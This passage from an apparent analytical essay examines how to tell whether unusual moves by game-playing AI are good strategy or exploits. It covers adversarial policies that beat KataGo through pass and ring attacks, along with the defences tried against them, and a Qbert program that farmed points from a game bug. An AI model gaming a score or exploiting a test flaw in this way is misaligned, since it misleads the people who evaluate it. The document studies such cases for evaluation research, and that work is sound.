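The engine's strength also matters. Regan and colleagues limited their engines to search depths at which each played at a rating of roughly 2700, and more than 100,000 of the moves they graded were by players rated at least 2700. Engines of that strength are adequate for comparing averages over thousands of moves, but they are a weak basis for overruling one of those players on a single move.

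### Strong replies that the opponent may not find

An engine normally assumes that the opponent will reply well. If a trap works only when the opponent makes a mistake, the engine grades it by the reply that refutes it. That grade is correct for perfect play, but the trap may still be the better practical choice against an opponent who is unlikely to find the reply.

Anderson and colleagues describe a milder case, in which two moves both preserve a draw but one leaves the opponent with a harder position. Endgame tables give the moves equal value. To see how much the difference could matter, we can use the model that the researchers fitted to their data. If a fraction β of the opponent's legal moves are blunders, and the opponent is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then:

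chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the online amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. Suppose 30% of the opponent's legal replies are blunders after one drawing move, and 90% are blunders after another.

| Opponent | Blunder rate when β = 0.3 | Blunder rate when β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Online amateurs (c = 15) | 3% | 38% |
| Tournament players (c = 100) | 0.4% | 8% |

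The harder position is the better choice for a player trying to beat a human, though a perfect opponent would draw from either position. The figures are approximate because the model does not account for how easy each blunder is to recognise.

This problem may also affect average grades. Regan and colleagues found that human players made larger errors, as measured by engines, when either side had a substantial advantage. They discuss Stedile's argument that players sensibly take more risks when a mistake is less likely to change the result, and that engines punish those risks more severely than human opponents do.

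Regan and colleagues tested Stedile's explanation by comparing players whose opponents were rated 150 points higher or lower. A rating gap that size changed the expected score by as much as an advantage of more than a pawn on Stockfish's scale. If players were responding rationally to risk, they should have played most accurately in positions that were uneven by a similar amount. They still played most accurately in level positions, which counts against Stedile's explanation, although Regan and colleagues called this only a partial test. The result concerns why people make these errors and does not show that engines grade risky moves fairly.

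### Why poker often has no best move

In poker, equilibrium play often requires mixing different actions with the same cards. Billings gives the example of a situation that calls for bluffing 10% of the time. The player has some freedom over when to bluff, so there is generally no single best move. If an engine happens to fold and the program under test bluffs, the disagreement is not evidence of an error.

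Grading each action by its expected value avoids that false alarm but can miss a real weakness. In Ankenman and Chen's simplified game, half of the first player's hands win, and the pot and the bet are both 1. Against an equilibrium opponent, a bluff breaks even, so it earns the same as giving up.

A program that bluffs with every losing hand will therefore pass a check of every individual bluff against the equilibrium opponent. Yet the correct strategy bluffs with only half of those hands. An opponent who notices the excess can call every time:

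average return = ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5

The equilibrium strategy would earn at least 0.75, so bluffing too often costs the program 0.25 of the pot against this opponent. Researchers can detect the fault only by examining how often the program bluffs across many hands, or by calculating a best response to its whole strategy. Comparing its frequencies with those of a single equilibrium strategy can still cause false alarms, because different choices of bluffing hands may be equally safe.

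### Illegal moves on unfamiliar chessboards

Some strange moves are so bad that an analyst can recognize them as mistakes without an engine's estimate or any assumption about the opponent. Pleiss and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to recommend a move in 1,500 chess positions. A third were opening positions that had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. They created another third by making ten random legal moves for each side. For the rest, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which produced boards unlike those in normal games.

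The proportion of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became less familiar:

| Program | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An illegal move cannot be a good strategy that the judge fails to understand, because the rules are the same on every board and a short calculation shows whether a move follows them. Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves stronger evidence of weakness than the increase in centipawn loss, because they did not test humans on the same boards, and unfamiliar positions may be harder for any player.

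The table exaggerates how much of the problem comes from unfamiliarity alone. The side to move was in check in 54% of the randomly arranged positions, compared with 0.4% of the common openings. A player in check has to deal with the threat to the king, and illegal moves were much more common in positions with check. Among positions without check, the rate of illegal moves still rose from the second group to the third for every model, but by less.

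Some of Claude's failures were also failures to follow instructions. In 40% of the randomly arranged positions, it wrote out its reasoning instead of giving the short answer requested and reached the length limit. Excluding those answers lowers its illegal-move rate from 72.0% to 54.3%, although the remaining positions may differ in difficulty from the excluded ones.

Both language models in the table ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The researchers also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which helped considerably. It then made no illegal moves in positions reached by random play, but still made them in more than 10% of randomly arranged positions. The researchers collected the answers between September 2025 and March 2026, so the rates may not apply to later models. Testing only common openings would have hidden most of the weakness in the tested models.

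## Searching for an opponent that can exploit the program

A program can beat every known rival and still have a large weakness if none of those rivals steers the game towards it. Move-by-move checks can also miss the weakness, because they cover only the positions that researchers choose to grade. Researchers can search for it directly, either by computing a best response to the program or by training a player solely to beat it.

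### How Billings beat his own program

SPARBOT finished ahead of five of its six opponents in a round-robin tournament that Billings ran for limit hold'em programs. SPARBOT is the public name for the PsOpti programs, which follow an equilibrium strategy for a much smaller version of the game. Such a strategy does not adjust to an opponent's mistakes, so it can win by only a small margin even when those mistakes are serious.

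SPARBOT beat POKI, another Alberta program, by 0.093 small bets a game, but VEXBOT, which builds a statistical model of its opponent during the match, beat it by 0.601. Billings himself won more than 0.8 a game, which is more than POKI would have lost by folding every hand.

SPARBOT also had hidden weaknesses. VEXBOT was the only program to finish ahead of it. The lead of 0.052 small bets a game was less than two standard errors, but a later version won by 0.145. Billings did even better after studying SPARBOT's play for many thousands of games, and could beat it at more than ten times the rate of any other human who had faced it.

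Billings describes several faults in SPARBOT. It rarely checked or called with a strong hand, so a check or call usually meant weakness and gave the opponent a good chance to bluff. If the opponent checked first, SPARBOT usually bet, which let the opponent raise. After two or three raises before the flop, it would often fold to one small bet on the flop, although the pot offered at least seven times the price of calling. If we ignore later bets, a call at that price needs to win at most one time in eight to break even. Billings thinks this fault probably arose because his group built the strategy from separate models of the early and late betting rounds, which did not fit together well.

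Billings helped design SPARBOT, so an outsider would probably have needed longer to find these faults. But he says he could explain an effective counter-strategy to another expert in a few sentences, and SPARBOT would never adapt to it.

### Local best response in no-limit poker

Researchers can compute an exact best response in limit hold'em. The no-limit version that programs play in competitions has more than 10^160 decision points, which is far too many. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling therefore developed an approximation called local best response, which they describe in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. It needs access to the program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand. The method then plays against the program as follows:

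1. At the start, it treats every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the program's probability of taking that action with it. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it estimates the value of each available action, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that both players will otherwise check or call until the end.
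4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value.

If the method has no bet to match, the value of betting an amount a is:

value = f × pot + (1 − f) × (w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a)

Here f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the chance of beating it if it does not. Suppose the pot is 10 and the method's hand would win 30% of the time, so checking is worth 3. Suppose also that a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and that the hand wins 15% of the time when the program stays in. Betting is then worth 6 + 0.4 × (3 − 8.5) = 3.8, so the method bets.

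Local best response plays legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested it on two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean and on Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. They also tested a program that did not group similar hands. The table shows how much the method won, in big blinds per 100 hands.

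| Program | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | Pot-sized and all-in bets only, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 62 | 404 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 57 | 385 | 468 |
| Slumbot | 76 | 402 | 376 |
| Act1 | 243 | 260 | 330 |
| Program without hand grouping | 161 | −54 | 240 |

A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands. Each of the four competition programs would lose more than four times as much to its worst possible opponent, even though tiny margins separated the leading programs of 2016 in play against one another. The search won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, although Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

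Lisý and Bowling also identified a likely cause. The competition programs' simplified games almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so these bets do not require the translation between bet sizes that had caused trouble for Claudico. The method still won heavily with them. Most of its winnings against the competition programs therefore came from the way those programs treat groups of similar hands as identical.

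These figures don't predict what the programs would lose in an ordinary match, where an opponent cannot look up a program's exact probabilities and has to infer them from the hands the program plays.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

Local best response relies on simple assumptions about how a poker hand will continue, which do not carry over to Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns only to beat one program. Their target was the strongest KataGo network available in 2022.

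The adversary could make only legal moves. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its internal settings. They changed the usual self-play training in four ways:

- The adversary played against fixed versions of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When the adversary searched ahead, KataGo's policy network supplied the moves for KataGo's turns.
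- The adversary began with a random network, partly to encourage it to find weaknesses instead of simply becoming a stronger Go player.
- It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning more than half its games, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version, and later they gave the latest version more and more search.

Search is measured in visits. Each visit typically adds one position to the tree of continuations a program examines before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is stronger than any human with more than about 128 visits a move.

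### An attack that depended on the scoring rule

The first adversary took one corner of the board and let KataGo surround nearly everything else. It also put a few stones inside KataGo's area, where they had little chance of surviving. When it then passed, KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won on the final count.

The adversary won because the games used Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board without discussion between the players. Under these rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones, so the adversary's stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. Human players would normally have agreed that those stones were dead, removed them and given KataGo the win.

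This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Its win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because it worked only under computer rules. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) respond that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans play. They think the attack fails under human rules largely by luck.

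Wang and colleagues add that KataGo lost under the rules it was configured to play. It had trained on many combinations of rules, including this one, which was among the most common, and its network received the current rules as input. The researchers had also turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass more like a human.

Their reply shows that KataGo was making an error. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move in each game, it estimated its win probability at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was about to lose by 86. But the objection is right on the question most players care about, because the attack is not evidence that KataGo misjudges which stones are alive, and a small amount of search prevents it.

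The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could not change the result. The adversary lost every game against the patched version. The patch also introduced a fault in seki, a standoff where whichever player moves first loses stones. In one such position, the unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to make a move and lost by 25.5. An adversary that beat the patched version might therefore have been exploiting the patch rather than a weakness in KataGo itself, so the researchers tested their next adversary on both versions.

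### The attack on ring-shaped groups

Training against the patched program produced an adversary that won in a completely different way. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary set up a small group and lured KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones. It then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo could usually have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur could easily do.

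The results against the unpatched program were:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo but was not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits a move and did no better with more, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

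Training took about 2,200 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and later work with a higher estimate for KataGo put it at 10%. Most of the computing power went to KataGo's own searching, because the adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

Two observations connect the losses to the ring. KataGo typically estimated its win probability at above 99% for most of the game, then lowered the estimate sharply when the ring was about to be captured, often only one move before. The adversary set up rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, though it also played on smaller ones.

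The researchers also compared the network's internal responses to two positions that differed by a single stone, which was enough to break the ring. A few parts of one late layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same parts had changed in a version of KataGo trained on ring positions. These findings suggest where the misjudgement occurs, but they do not explain why training produced it.

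### Other programs, and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also still choosing moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, an independently run version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. Fifteen games is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for his win rate starts at about 68%. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

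Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. Gleave and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack against strong programs, including SAI and the Chinese program FineArt. The weakness was therefore not limited to one KataGo network. *Approximate exploitability* had also described a similarly trained adversary that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits a move.

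The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its moves are bad against nearly any other opponent, but they work against KataGo. Odd play that wins is therefore not necessarily good play in general, and the win may be better evidence of the loser's weakness than of the winner's strength.

### What makes an exploit convincing

One win is weak evidence. Lee, for example, beat AlphaGo once but lost the next game. The ring attack worked in hundreds of games against the same program, so luck cannot explain it. The adversary's poor play at ordinary Go also matters, because if it had beaten everyone, its wins over KataGo might have shown only that it was the stronger player.

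Repeated success is not enough to show a real weakness, because the attack that relied on passing also worked almost every time. That attack depended on a scoring rule that people do not normally use, while capturing a ring counts under any version of the rules. It also helps to know why an exploit works, because researchers can then predict when it will fail, as the ring attack did on small boards. An exploit is more convincing when other people can use it. Pelrine's wins showed that the attack was not just a memorised sequence of moves that happened to beat one network.

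Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose a useful test for telling a real weakness from an unfamiliar strategy. A hypothetical all-knowing observer may stop a losing game at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves. The program fails the test if that person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result without hindsight. The observer picks the moment because the person couldn't be expected to know when the program was about to go wrong.

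KataGo fails this test in the ring games, because an ordinary player would capture the group inside the ring. AlphaGo's move 37 does not fail it, because AlphaGo won that game and playing a human's move instead could not have improved the result.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer beat the program, winning none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same KataGo network, which used 4,096 visits.

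Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo and the other programs vulnerable to the attack had used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small local patterns. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group was safe, which would fail on large groups.

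| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring, new adversary | 81% | 5% |
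| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, final adversary from the nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gave up two stones for no good reason, in a position where it then needed to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made that capture illegal, so the adversary could revive a group that had seemed dead. This exploit also depends on a rule, but most versions of Go have a similar one, and KataGo's network received an input marking the illegal moves. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

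The defences made attacks harder. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to the ring attack, but less often than the 2022 network had. Nine rounds of training produced a version that reliably beat the earlier adversaries when it had at least a little search. However, that version won only 34% of its games against the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, so the added protection did not indicate better play overall.

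The transformer result is evidence that the convolutional design is not the only cause of the weakness. The researchers estimate that the transformer played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The very large compute figure in the table is misleading because it includes the adversary's earlier training against KataGo, and because the transformer itself had received comparatively little training. The extra training needed to attack the transformer took less compute than training the transformer did.

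Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. If a program treats rings as safe, two copies of it will rarely exploit each other's rings, so the training games contain little to correct the mistake. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not compare self-play with another training method.

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, so the results do not show how well the ring attack would work against the KataGo that Shin played in July 2026. Shin's win with a two-stone head start does not show this either.

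### When the search finds nothing

A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search shows only that one method, with a certain amount of access and computing power, did not find one. For example, when limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, local best response lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands to Lisý and Bowling's program without hand grouping, although an exact best response with the same choices would have won 9. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 240.

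The winnings also depended on when the method was allowed to bet. It won 76 big blinds per 100 hands from Slumbot when it could bet from the first round, and 376 when it had to check or call until the last two rounds. In the first setting, it bet heavily too early, which made Slumbot fold before there was much money to win. Researchers who tried only that setting would have missed most of the weakness.

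A failed search can give a precise limit on one opponent's win rate but little information about other opponents. If an adversary loses all n of its games, the 95% upper limit on its true win rate is roughly 3/n. The original ring adversary lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 network, so the limit on its win rate is about 6%. That limit applies only to that adversary and to the amount of search the network used in those games. Further training soon produced an adversary that won almost half its games against the same network when the network searched more.

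The version of KataGo from the nine-round experiment was also easier to exploit than one search suggested. One new adversary stalled at a 4% win rate against it at 4,096 visits, while the final adversary from the nine rounds won 59% at the same setting. Public use is an even less reliable way to find weaknesses. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

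A failed search for an exploit is more informative when the same method has recently worked on a similar program. If an attack that once took 2,000 GPU-days fails after 20,000 on a new version, the new version is probably harder to exploit by that method. Researchers should report how much computing power they used, what access they had to the program and whether their method can find a known weakness. Trying different methods also helps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, describes MADRID, which doesn't train an opponent first but looks directly for situations that a program handles badly.

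Only a complete calculation can rule out every exploit. Researchers have come close in limit hold'em by computing a near-equilibrium strategy, but nobody can do the same calculation for Go on a full board.

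## Replaying the test under changed rules, interfaces and limits

A program may win with a strange strategy because the strategy is good, or because something else in the contest favours the program. Its controls may be faster than human hands, the game's code may contain a bug, or the opponent may be badly equipped. The scoring may reward something other than good play, which was the objection to the first attack on KataGo.

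Researchers can separate these causes by changing one condition, replaying the games and checking whether the advantage remains. Suppose a program wins 90% of its games at full speed. If it still wins 88% when limited to human speed, speed explains little of its success. If it wins only 40%, its strategy depended on speed, and a human player would be unwise to copy it.

A replay can mislead if the program has never trained under the new condition. A program that has always received the whole map as data will probably play badly through a camera at first, even if its strategy doesn't need the wider view. Researchers can let it train with the camera, but it may then learn a different strategy, which would make its results weaker evidence about the old one.

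### AlphaStar's speed and view

StarCraft II is a real-time video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, with much of the map hidden. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that in every game the map was the same and both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO specialises in another race, so MaNa's defeat is better evidence of AlphaStar's strength.

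The news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* describes several choices by AlphaStar that professionals would normally question, such as building more workers than its mineral fields could use efficiently. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar in a league of competing versions, where risky early attacks gave way to other strategies, including this one. Building extra workers therefore seems to have worked against those versions. The ten wins don't show whether it helped against people, because AlphaStar might have won with fewer workers too.

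TLO said that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". MaNa said the games had shown him how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions, so some of his usual skill may have been useless against a program. DeepMind also used a different version of AlphaStar from the league in each game, so neither player could learn one opponent's habits over five games.

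Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* advised readers to be sceptical of DeepMind's claims, including those about speed. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose use of rapid-fire keys inflated his figure. But an average reveals little about how fast a program acts in the moments that decide a battle. In a ten-minute game, a program could act 1,000 times a minute during 30 seconds of fighting and 242 times a minute otherwise, and still average 280. Five days after publishing its account, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of action were sometimes faster than either player's.

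People also see only part of the map at a time and have to move a camera to see the rest, whereas AlphaStar received data on every visible unit at once. Oriol Vinyals, one of its developers, said in an online discussion that the team gave the program this wider view mostly to save computation.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in a live exhibition game. Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out that AlphaStar had lost once it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages. The camera may well have mattered, but this was only one game, and the camera wasn't the only change. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the original league, and MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times.

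DeepMind's own comparison came closer to changing only one condition. DeepMind trained two new versions in the same way, one with the full view and one with the camera. Both passed 7,000 on its internal rating scale, above its estimates for TLO and MaNa, and the camera version was almost as strong as the full-view version. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the wider view.

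The comparison supports that conclusion only for the view, because it did not vary the program's speed. It also relied on ratings from DeepMind's internal leaderboard, where the opponents were other programs, which may not take advantage of a player's limited view as a person would.

In October DeepMind (2019) announced a version that used a camera and had stricter limits, set with TLO's help, on how often it could act. DeepMind's paper on this version, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argues that the game's designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the nature of the game. AlphaStar played anonymously against people online. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*.

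This later version was clearly strong. Its results are weaker evidence about the December games, because DeepMind had changed the training as well as the limits. Anonymity removed any special respect or suspicion that people might show towards a machine, but it also gave them little chance to prepare for this particular opponent and look for its weaknesses.

TLO's comments suggest that speed affected which strategies AlphaStar chose, as well as how well it carried them out. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, he called its play before the limits "a little bit degenerate". It often favoured a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after the limits came in. TLO had worked on those limits, so he may have been inclined to favour them. If he was right, though, relying on one type of unit was a good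 strategy for a very fast player but could be a bad one for a human.

### OpenAI Five's restricted game

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five, a program that controlled a whole team, beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes two restrictions on the game OpenAI Five played. Only 17 of the 117 heroes were available, and players could not use items that let them control several units at once. Since each hero can appear only once in a game, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairs of teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion for all 117. OpenAI Five had trained for ten months with a restricted set of heroes, while OG's experience came mainly from the full game. The result against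 OG therefore shows that OpenAI Five was very strong at the restricted game, but not how it would have done with every hero available.

OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250, and its reaction time did not depend on what was happening in the game. It also received all the visible information at every step, whereas people have to click to see some of it. Berner and colleagues do not believe the differences in information significantly affected the comparison with humans.

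Compared with human players, OpenAI Five moved heroes around the map more often, used up resources more readily and was more willing to attack with a hero close to death. However, OpenAI's programmers hand-coded the order in which it bought items, so criticism of that order applies to their choices rather than to anything the system learned.

Attacking with a weak hero is risky and might work only for a player with precise and consistent reactions. One way to test this is for people to try it themselves. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Dota 2 player William "Blitz" Lee, who lost to OpenAI Five and said that it had introduced a style of play "that we pretty much just copy now". If people win more games with the copied habits, those habits do not require a machine's reactions. But Lee did not say in this remark which habits he meant or how well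 they worked. He was also not a neutral witness, since OpenAI credits him as an adviser, test opponent and commentator.

After the match with OG, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit it. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. This figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without them, the win rate was 99.0%.

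Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them, so 13 of the wins came from teams that had already beaten it. The totals don't show whether the repeat winners had found a reliable method or were good players who kept trying. To tell, researchers would need to know at least how many games each team played.

The program had room to improve. OpenAI later trained another version from scratch for two months, and this version won more than 98% of its games against the one that had beaten OG.

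### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The Register's *Checkmate* reports that Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. AlphaZero had much more powerful hardware. DeepMind had also not used the latest version of Stockfish, and had given it only one gigabyte of memory for storing the results of earlier searches.

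The time limit was another problem. Each program had one minute per move, whereas tournaments normally give each player a total amount of time to divide between moves. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said that a lot of work had gone into making the program recognise critical positions and spend longer on them. The fixed limit prevented Stockfish from spending that extra time.

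The Register also cited the thousands of specialised chips that DeepMind used to train AlphaZero. These are relevant to how impressive the achievement was, but not to whether AlphaZero's moves were good. The hardware used during the games matters more, because a player that can search further may beat one with better judgement.

DeepMind changed several of these conditions for the final paper, which David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018. Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory for its searches and access to endgame tables. Each side had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. The two programs still used different hardware, with AlphaZero running on specialised chips.

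| Match | Games | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 2018 | 1,000 | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57.5% | about 52 |

AlphaZero still had an advantage, but it was only about half as large in rating points. The two scores differ by about 2.8 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. At least some of the complaints were therefore probably justified, but DeepMind changed too many things at once to show which ones.

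The 2018 paper also reports wins against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and in games that started from set opening positions. It was right to call AlphaZero strong in 2017, but the first match probably exaggerated its lead.

### EURISKO's fleets and an Atari bug

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament for Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game of battles between spaceship fleets. Players designed their fleets in advance, within a fixed budget and a long set of rules. Lenat used his program EURISKO, which tested designs in simulated battles and could revise its own rules of thumb. He won the tournament with a fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships that carried many small weapons.

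The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a new fleet. In accounts based on his recollections, one of its tactics was to destroy its own damaged ships so that they did not slow the others down. This would probably be a terrible idea in a real navy, but the other players could have used the same rules. It is therefore fair to call the fleets strong tournament entries, but it would be fair to say they exploit the test if someone presented them as a discovery about warfare.

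Lenat changed the fleet to suit the new rules for the 1982 tournament, so it was not a true replay. The tournament shows that he and EURISKO could adapt, but not that the 1981 fleet would have kept its advantage.

It is also hard to know how much EURISKO contributed. Other people saw Lenat win, but what we know about how the fleets were designed comes largely from him. In a 1983 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40%. He had regularly reviewed the program's results and removed bad ideas, so its designs also reflected his expert judgment. A fairer test of the program would have compared fleets that Lenat designed with and without it.

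In the Atari game Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its cubes. *Back to Basics* (2018), by Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, describes a program that completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. Because of a bug, the game did not continue to the next level. The cubes began to blink, and the program collected almost a million points before its time ran out.

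The jumping was an excellent way to earn points, which was all that the training rewarded, though someone watching without the score might have thought the program had broken down. But it was unreliable, since the same program scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games with different starting conditions.

"Exploits the test" is the right verdict if the score is meant to measure how well a program plays Qbert as its designers intended. Researchers could measure that by fixing the bug and running the program again. They should also train a copy on the corrected game, because the original may have neglected the later levels once it found an easier source of points.

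### ARC-AGI-3's human yardstick

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what the goal is. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A program scores higher by completing more levels and using fewer actions.

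ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but a typical person does not get a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. People who failed a level don't count towards its baseline, so baselines for hard levels probably reflect better players than those for easy levels.

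This yardstick does not penalise a program for an unfamiliar solution that takes no more actions than the human baseline. Long calculations between actions do not affect the score either, but extra exploration lowers it. According to OpenAI, models are not told how they will be scored. A model with no reason to save actions might therefore make the sensible choice to explore thoroughly and receive a low score for it.

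### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model the game state, manages its memory and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations (compaction).

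| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results on each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, changing the harness raised the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning on the Standard one.

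In July, OpenAI had found a likely reason for such gaps when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

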